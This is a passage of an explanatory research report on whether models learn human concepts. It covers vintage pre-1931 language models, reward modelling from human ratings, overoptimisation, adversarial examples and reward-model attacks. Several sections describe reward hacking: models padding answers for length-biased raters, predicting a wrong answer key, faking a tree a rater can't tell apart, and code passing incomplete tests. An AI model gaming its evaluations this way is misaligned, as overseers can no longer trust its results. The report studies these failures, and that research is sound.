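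So training can combine evidence spread across documents, and the model can then state the conclusion. This goes further than BrainBench, and it contrasts with the reversal curse, in which models that learn "A is B" fail to infer "B is A". But the inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated hidden facts. The models had also learned a lot about Paris in pretraining, so they only had to attach a new name to a concept they already had.

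In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues examined the internal activity of models after several experiments of this kind. In many cases, fine-tuning did little more than add one fixed list of numbers to that activity, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. This is still leakage, but it requires much less than building a new concept.

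In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that required it. The models struggled, though those that had also learned from ordinary language did better. The test was very small and used an old type of model, and people once had to invent zero too.

### Models from before 1931

A *vintage language model* learns only from text written before a chosen year, so anything people discovered later can serve as a test question. The largest well-documented one is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents, journals and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

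Asking a current chatbot to forget everything after 1930 would be simpler, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when it is only causally related to the question. A chatbot might avoid mentioning the Second World War and still write about the 1930s as if a war were coming.

Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* history feature and measured its surprise in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This fits a model that predicts the near future a little better than the distant future. But later descriptions also contain more unfamiliar names and words, which would raise the surprise even if the model could predict the event in general terms.

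They also asked vintage models to write programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff. Each prompt contained some working programs as examples, and each model had 100 chances at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on web text, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, talkie had to undo a cipher that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign in the example to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions. It is evidence that talkie can use the idea, but because the example program supplied nearly everything else, it doesn't show that talkie could have come up with the idea itself.

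Several other researchers have built vintage models. Economic historians in the History LLMs project trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, on 80 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, which have 3.29 billion parameters each.

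The choice of cutoff determines which discoveries a model can be tested on. The training text for talkie ends in 1930 and already covers relativity and quantum theory, so its makers point to later inventions such as Turing's machines (1936) and xerography (1942). TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, between Einstein's special and general theories of relativity. *GPT-1905*, the model card for Hla's second model, puts that model's cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so its training text covers Max Planck's early work on quanta but not photons or special relativity.

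### How later knowledge gets in

Such tests can't show that a model recovered unstated knowledge if its training text contains the answers. Researchers often call this problem "temporal leakage", but this report uses *contamination* because "leakage" here means learning what people haven't put into words.

Talkie's makers trained a classifier to remove documents that looked too modern, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The full version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern introduction or footnote in an old book is enough to put such information in the training data.

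Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's mistakes to misdated texts. Library records often date a journal by the year it began. One series on American minerals started in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got through the date filter. An early version of TypewriterLM appears to have learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

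They also tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. Under strict marking, an answer needed the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Lenient marking didn't require the year. The table shows results for the conversational versions of four models. The smallest, TimeCapsuleLLM, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, but its training data still contains some modern text, because it sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

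| Model | Text up to | Earlier events known (strict) | Earlier events known (lenient) | Later events known (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The scores for later events are low, but a model that can't recall the events it did read about would score low even if its corpus were full of modern text. The questions also cover famous events, not physics. A single misdated encyclopaedia with an article on relativity would hardly change these scores, but would invalidate a test of whether the model can discover relativity.

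*SciTBERT* (2026) is stricter about dates. It describes a family of models for scientific text, one for each year, and dates every document by the latest time someone could have written it. Each model has its own tokenizer, because even a list of common word pieces can reveal that a term later became important. The models fill in missing words instead of writing answers, so they could help rank hypotheses but not state them.

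Contamination can also come from the software that turns scanned pages into text. The most accurate modern systems sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues used older systems, which make many more errors. In their experiments, training on the raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

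Post-training is another source of modern influence. To make talkie conversational, its makers first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the style of modern web lists. TypewriterLM's makers allowed only answers made of words from the relevant historical passage, plus a short list of words like "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, although modern models still helped choose which examples to keep.

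Tests can also understate what a model knows. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from a common-sense test in older English, for example by replacing "baking cookies" with "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of TypewriterLM, a vintage model, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A vintage model may therefore fail a question partly because of its wording.

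Results also depend on how the models are scored. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Vintage models did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. Vintage models seem to recover regularities better than they can state them, though they also have much less post-training, which alone would make them worse at writing answers.

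### Quanta and relativity

Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, asked GPT-1900 the most ambitious questions. Hla wanted the model to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, they included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

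GPT-1900 occasionally gave a striking answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's light quanta. But it mostly failed, and 张 reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Even the striking answer may not have been new. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model trained on text from before 1900 could have picked up this idea and applied it to ordinary light. Einstein's proposal was useful because it tied the energy of each quantum to the light's frequency, E = hν, which explains why dim violet light can release electrons where bright red light can't. A model that describes light as pulses without giving that relation hasn't found the regularity.

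The grading is also hard to interpret. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained with rewards for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better, but the card doesn't explain what 0.58 means. Whoever designs rewards for a good explanation of the photoelectric effect also knows the modern explanation, so the model can learn some of it from the rewards.

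Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, also notes that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some text from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 appears to descend from that base. Hla later built a separate line of models from strictly pre-1900 text. But Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, so removing misdated books would not remove every modern influence. The model's failures are better evidence than its successes because it may have had so many hints.

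### The 1911 test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test for general intelligence. A language model would be trained on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. As of September 2026, no model had been reported to pass.

The attempts so far are weak evidence about whether a stronger model could. On the common-sense test before rewriting, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models.

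Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned almost entirely from English, but most of what Einstein drew on was in other languages, including his earlier papers and the work of Planck and Riemann in German. A model trained on English can't recover what English text didn't record, so a fair test would need a multilingual corpus.

Training would also do little to reward a model for discovering general relativity. One of the main observations that Newton's theory couldn't explain was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit by about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. A model that worked out general relativity would therefore save almost no bits when predicting the text of 1911. The marsh rule needed about 1,070 log entries to save as many bits as it takes to state, and general relativity takes far more bits to state and had far fewer observations to explain.

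In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) makes a more general argument of this type. Zahavy separates three kinds of reasoning. *Deduction* derives consequences from premises, *induction* finds general rules from many cases, and *abduction* proposes a new hypothesis to explain something. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if given Einstein's starting assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have found them by induction, because there was too little data, or by deduction, because they were premises. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of finding such assumptions, and suggests that models of the physical world that also learn from images might be able to.

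The point about data seems right, but the conclusion is too strong. Besides observations, text from before 1911 included the mathematics of curved spaces and many examples of scientists proposing new explanations, and learning from those examples would help a model predict text. Training by induction can also produce a network that does something other than induction, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

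Other researchers avoid old text. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms and test whether current models can solve them. However, these models were trained on text about the discoveries and may recognise one even without its usual terms. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests building artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no existing text could reveal, and asking AI systems to find simple theories of them. The paper adds that if systems succeed in artificial worlds and on historical tests but make no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

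### Predicting orbits without gravity

The network mentioned earlier that predicted planetary orbits well had learned in something close to such an artificial world, though its law was Newton's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. In all of them, the force between a planet and its sun followed

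F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. If the network had been computing with Newton's law, a little training should have been enough to make its answers fit that law. But the program found a formula that looked nothing like Newton's, and a different one for each group of solar systems. General-purpose language models also did badly when the researchers showed them some of the forces and asked for the rest, even though all of the models could have recited the law.

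The network could predict orbits without learning the law of gravity because orbits are ellipses. Anyone who has seen part of an ellipse can draw the rest without knowing about force, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. So the network recovered and used the shape of the paths, but not the more general law, which also applies to falling objects. The language models, by contrast, could state Newton's law but didn't use it.

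In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa presents this as a finding about what models have done so far, not what they could do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that a bigger orbit network might succeed, since this one had only 109 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues, suggests that size isn't the main issue. The researchers first had a network predict positions in an orbit as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of tokens, and added noise to its input positions. It then learned to fit ellipses properly. When they also limited its input to the immediate past, it could no longer fit a whole curve and began to represent forces instead. The loss had left open which of these two good explanations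 the network would learn, and an inductive bias decided it. But the researchers knew that a planet's next position depends only on its current state, and they built this into the network. It would be harder to choose the right restriction for a law that nobody knows yet.

### What the discoveries of 2026 add

AI systems are now making discoveries of their own, so it may seem odd to worry about small vintage models. In May 2026 one system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and others settled more famous problems later in the year. Mullainathan called the May result real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force, though it had also drawn on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

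These results show that AI systems can go beyond what people have stated. But we can't credit the results to text alone, because the systems also trained on tasks with automatic checks and used tools such as programs and proof checkers. To find out what the text contributed, researchers would have to give the same problems to models that had only been pretrained and had no tools, then compare the results.

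Mathematics is also a poor test of leakage because a system with enough computing power can derive a theorem from definitions and axioms, even if no human record contains a trace of it. The link between the marsh wind and fever can't be derived this way, so if nobody recorded the wind, somebody has to measure it. Some research groups now let AI systems plan experiments that robots carry out. If such a system finds the link, the decisive evidence may come from its own measurements rather than from human text.

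## Do human evaluations convey what the evaluators mean?

The training signal from human ratings contains only the rater's judgement, not the rater's reasons or what the rater believed the answer said or did. Ratings still look like a more direct way to convey meaning than text, because the rater is judging the model's own answer.

### From a judgement to a number

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wasps' nest, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B because only A mentions protective clothing. The dataset records the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason. If A is also longer and more polite, its length or its politeness would explain the choice equally well.

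To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer y to a question x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Each response's score combines everything raters cared about into one number, which is the same for all raters. If half of them want short answers and half want detail, the fitted score doesn't describe either group's preferences.

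The reward model is usually a language model whose output is this score instead of a next token. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*, training lowers

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

This loss is higher when the reward model gives the rater's choice a lower probability. The earlier calculation of leakage therefore also applies here, with the choice in place of the next token. Any feature that helps predict the choice can lower the loss, whether or not the rater had it in mind.

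Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

average r(x, y) − β × KL(new model‖starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the model close to what it would have written anyway, good or bad. Among other things, this helps to keep the answers grammatical. The human meaning in the penalty comes from pretraining and from imitating chosen answers, not from the raters. Some methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they rely on the same kind of data.

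### Raters who favour length

Suppose extra detail improves an answer up to 300 words, and anything beyond that is padding that makes it worse. Busy raters don't notice the padding and give half a point for every extra 100 words. A reward model that predicts these raters perfectly would give the scores in the middle column:

| Length | Reward | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 0 | 0 |
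| 300 words | 1 | 2 |
| 500 words | 2 | 1 |
| 700 words | 3 | 0 |
| 900 words | 4 | −1 |

Training makes the answers better at first, then worse, while the reward keeps rising. Raters would choose the 900-word answer over the 300-word one 95% of the time.

Whether the penalty prevents this depends on β. Suppose the starting model writes 300-word answers one time in 10 and 900-word answers one time in 1,000. Always writing 300 words then has a divergence of 2.30 *nats* (units based on natural logarithms), and always writing 900 words has a divergence of 6.91. Of these two policies, training favours the longer answers if 4 − 6.91β is greater than 1 − 2.30β, which is true when β is below about 0.65. The developer cannot determine from the ratings which side of 0.65 to choose.

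Real raters seem to have a milder version of this bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a "consistent but modest" preference for longer answers. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, finds that people prefer the longer answer when the difference in length is moderate but the shorter one when it is very large. The effect was much bigger in *JudgmentBench* (2026). Annotators preferred the better answer 70.3% of the time in the original versions, where it was almost always longer, but only 43.7% of the time when the lengths were reversed. However, shortening the better answer may also have removed useful analysis.

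A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that learning from ratings greatly amplifies a slight preference for length, and that raters also reward flattery. But people sometimes want a long answer, and two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions that called for one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics and found that an older one favoured wordy answers, while recent ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

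### Looking like a tree

Raters could learn to notice padding, but in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Leo Gao describes a problem that would remain even with careful raters. If an AI cuts down a tree and puts up a papier-mâché copy that the rater can't distinguish from the original, the rater will give the AI the same rating as before. The AI therefore learns "looks like a tree to the rater" from the ratings, although the rater meant "is a tree".

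To try to define what the rater meant, Gao imagines the rater refining their idea of a tree, for instance by studying a biology textbook. This process might never settle on one answer, or might take far too long. Even if it did settle, the refined concept would predict ratings less accurately than the procedure people actually use, because ratings include people's mistakes.

Gao argues that telling the AI to count only real trees "passes the buck", because the model still has to connect the word "real" to something in its own representation of the world. Gao compares the model to a person in a room with a computer that simulates everything outside, molecule by molecule. The person understands what "a real tree" means, but still has to find one among the simulated molecules. A network may never learn to connect the word to its representation if its training never required it.

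One commenter wondered whether the ordinary human procedure might be good enough for an honest, correctable assistant that doesn't pursue any goal too hard. Gao found this plausible and said the argument was about far more capable systems.

Wentworth makes a similar point with the example of an AI that takes an exam by working out what marks on the paper will please the grader. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth notes that exam-help services already advise students to guess which answer the graders will accept instead of taking the question literally. Suppose the answer key is wrong on five questions out of 100. A student who knows the subject perfectly gets 95, while a student who can predict the key gets 100. If scores are the only training signal, training favours predicting the key.

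But for the other 95 questions, knowing the subject may be the easiest way to predict the key, and a student who knows the subject has only five exceptions to learn. How much of the subject a network learns from ratings therefore depends on how often the raters are right and on what is easy for it to learn.

### Human labels without human features

The clearest evidence that human labels can teach nonhuman features comes from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggested that classifiers make these mistakes because they use real patterns in the images that people can't see. Many researchers had previously regarded the mistakes as quirks of the network.

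They called a feature *useful* if it is correlated with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. To test whether such features are useful on their own, they did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled photographs of CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they chose a target class, say "cat".
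3. They changed the pixels very slightly so that the classifier would label the photograph "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
4. They replaced the label "dog" with "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these relabelled photographs only.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set would look mislabeled, and someone who learned from it would call dogs cats. Yet the new classifier's accuracy was far above the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The researchers also ran the test on a version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

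| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet version accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. With a fixed target, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a classifier that relied on visible features would learn to label dogs as cats and do worse than chance. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that, with random targets, visible features may have contributed a little to the score.

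People chose the original labels, presumably by looking at ears, tails and wings. But a label only marks which photographs belong together, so the classifier could also use any pattern those photographs shared that was invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that developers who want a model to use features that are meaningful to humans will have to build human priors into its training.

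Later studies narrowed this result without overturning it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful when models are trained in other ways, so they may be less general than features people can see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers superposition as a rival explanation. The patterns may not be completely foreign to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people could guess, well above chance, which labels a machine had given most of the adversarial images they saw.

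Reward models have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a system to find answers that a reward model would score highly but other judges would call poor. The system succeeded against three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) also looks for such failures in meaningless text.

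These attacks show that reward models respond to things no rater meant to reward. They don't show whether the same features help predict ratings of ordinary answers, as the invisible patterns did for photographs. To find out, researchers could slightly alter rejected answers until a reward model preferred them, train a new reward model on the reversed choices, and test it on ordinary human comparisons. If it did well, the features would be real regularities in human judgement that people hadn't noticed. Otherwise they would probably be bugs.

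The image classifiers learned from pixels and labels alone, while a reward model starts from a language model that already represents many human concepts. The reward model can therefore use a concept such as "mentions protective clothing" without learning it from the ratings.

### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model is trained harder to maximize a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

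They then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's own score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the true score well:

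Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By 16 nats the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

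Random errors alone wouldn't normally produce this fall. If the errors and true quality were independent and followed bell curves of equal spread, each extra point of reward would still bring half a point of true quality on average. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors have a different distribution or something else causes the fall. In the length example, the cause is a rule that holds for ordinary answers but fails for the unusually long ones that training leads the model to produce.

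Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The penalty for drifting worked much like stopping the training early. It could prevent the fall in the true score but didn't improve that score at a given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and that correcting for length doesn't prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

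Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. If K is much larger than log M, the extra optimisation can't bring any more real improvement and may do harm. When the comparisons are the limit, doubling the gain takes about the fourth power of their number, so going from 1,000 comparisons to twice the gain would take a trillion. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score for the smallest reward models. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results confirm the slow growth better than the square root.

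Aouad and colleagues also replaced human raters with a model, which had 70 billion parameters. Such experiments can measure how far a reward model departs from its rater's judgements, but not how far those judgements depart from what the rater meant. If the rater accepts papier-mâché trees, they count as real trees in the results. With human raters, true quality could therefore start to fall earlier than it does in these curves.

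### Modelling what the rater believed

One way to reduce the second gap is to ask what the rater thought they were rating. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters approved because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that this approval was still informative. If developers know that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the rating as approval of holding the ball rather than of hovering in front of it.

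To make this precise, let R(i) be how much the rater values feature i. Let t(i) be how strongly the feature is really present, and b(i) how strongly the rater believes it is. Then

true value = Σ t(i) × R(i)

rating = Σ b(i) × R(i)

If developers know t and b, they can try to work out R from the ratings and use it to calculate the true value. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the rater never notices a flaw in any block, no rating depends on how much the rater dislikes flaws, so a reward that favours security flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

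Adding one block whose flaw the rater notices solves the problem. Suppose they give 1 point to the valid code whose flaw they missed, and −4 to equally valid code whose flaw they saw. The flaw must then be worth −5, so the first block's true value is also −4. More generally, the method can recover the rater's values if the combinations of features that raters believe they see are varied enough to account for the combinations that occur. Raters can make mistakes, but they have to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes.

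The difficulty is finding t and b. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations for the real features, and the same model for the rater's beliefs, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. This is a preliminary idea that they have not tested. It also assumes that human concepts can be read from the model's representations by a simple linear translation. The method therefore can't provide independent support for the human-semantics prior, because it needs part of that prior to be true.

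### Losses that reflect human biases

Another reply is that successful training methods already resemble human psychology. It draws on *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In their experiments, people typically weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that DPO and another popular method have a similar structure, in which an answer's value depends on a reference point and each further gain adds less. They call loss functions of this type *human-aware*. In their comparison, methods with such loss functions matched or beat the others at every model size, though the advantage was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

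People also misjudge probabilities. They might treat a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%, and a 60% chance of winning $50 as if it were 50%. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) proved that a standard technique for stabilising training (*clipping*) is a special case of a procedure that imitates this distortion. They then modified existing methods to clip more strictly and to keep updating the model that serves as the reference point.

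With these changes, training on a fixed set of answers worked as well as generating new answers throughout training, which is more expensive. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that a model trained on fixed answers beat GPT-4 Turbo a little over 15% of the time without the changes and about 25% with them.

This is useful engineering, but only weak evidence that the trained models share human concepts. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, not from the clipping that imitates misjudged probabilities. The changes also helped with mathematics problems, where human perception doesn't affect which answer is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes may help there because the reasoning is still in human language, but more stable training could also explain it. They acknowledge that they did not test their assumption that people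 misjudge a model's outputs the way they misjudge gambles.

Even if that assumption is right, it is about how people weigh outcomes, not which concepts they use to describe them. A loss can weight disappointment exactly as people do and still reward the papier-mâché tree. In one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, a method that replaced learned rewards with +1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones did as well as DPO for all but the largest model. This suggests that the loss's mathematical form can matter a great deal even when the signal carries very little detail about what people want.

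### Stronger or weaker?

A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information about the evaluator's preferences. The largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments has 300,000 comparisons, so it contains at most 37.5 kilobytes of this information, about as much as the text of a long magazine article. That is far too little to teach a model what wasps, trees and security flaws are. A reward model must get nearly all its concepts from pretraining, and the ratings mainly determine which of those concepts affect the score.

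Light optimisation against human ratings probably strengthens the human-semantics prior a little. Raters respond mostly to things they can describe, such as whether an answer is correct and polite, and the model stays close to what it learned from human text. Its outputs also become easier for people to use. But ratings don't remove any nonhuman concepts that the model picked up in pretraining, and training on them can reinforce such a concept if it happens to predict approval.

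Stronger optimisation weakens the prior, especially as a claim about computation and goals. Optimisation selects for whatever raises the score, and the overoptimisation experiments show that a higher score eventually stops meaning a better result even by the standards of the judge that supplied the labels. The relabelled photographs already count against treating the prior as a guarantee, because people supplied all the original labels and the classifiers still learned to use patterns that people can't see.

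## Does the argument hold when training goes beyond human text and judgement?

The argument from human text to human concepts assumes that a model's whole training signal comes from people. Developers now add other signals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025). A program can check the results of many such tasks without human judgement. Developers also train models on images and on text that other models wrote. Some human meaning usually still enters the loss, but sometimes very little.

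### When a program checks the answer

In the simplest training with a verifiable reward, the model reads a problem x, writes some reasoning z and gives an answer y. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. As Sullivan and Koller (2026) explain in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the average reward then depends only on the probability of the correct answer:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

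Here π stands for the probabilities the model assigns, and the sum covers every piece of reasoning it might write. The reasoning affects the reward only by making the right answer more or less likely. A model that reasoned in a private code would get the same reward as one that reasoned in English if both were right equally often.

Human concepts enter this kind of training through the problem and the test used to check the answer. Suppose a model is trained to write a program that assigns hotel guests to rooms. Somebody has to describe the task and choose some test bookings, and that person thinks in terms of guests and rooms. But the test only compares the program's output with the expected list, so the model gets the same reward whether it thought about guests or used a pattern nobody has a name for. A program that mishandles days when one guest leaves and another arrives also gets full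 marks if none of the test bookings includes such a day.

An answer's length and politeness don't affect its score on a software test, so these tests avoid some of the biases in human ratings. But they also don't penalize answers that people can't follow, as a human rater may.

### Images and measurements

For images, the answer depends on what the model is trained to predict. If it learns to write captions, the targets are human words, so the loss works much as it does for other text. If it learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, the targets are pixels, and human meaning enters only through what people chose to photograph and which pictures they kept.

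The relabelled photographs showed that image classifiers can learn patterns that people can't see, but Cammarata's results suggest that a network that does this can still be comprehensible.

Scientific measurements contain even less human meaning. Seismograph readings depend on somebody's choice of site, instrument and units, but they don't reflect anybody's idea of what an earthquake is. A model that predicts the next reading can lower its loss by learning any regularity in how the ground moves, whether or not seismologists have noticed it. Any argument that a model trained only on such readings has human concepts would have to rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis. A language model that has also read about earthquakes might connect the readings to concepts it already has.

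### How much does reinforcement learning change?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and later training to copy chosen answers. He accepts that reinforcement learning makes models far more useful, but claims that it contributes much less of what they know than you would expect from its share of the computing power.

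One reason is that reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single verdict. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens. If the model succeeds half the time, the verdict carries 1 bit of information. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the verdict carries only 0.011 bits on average. With an average surprise of 1 bit per token, 10,000 tokens of human text would carry 10,000 bits, although some of that is noise that no model could learn to predict. Byrnes roughly estimates that reinforcement learning could use half the computing power and supply 0.01% of the information.

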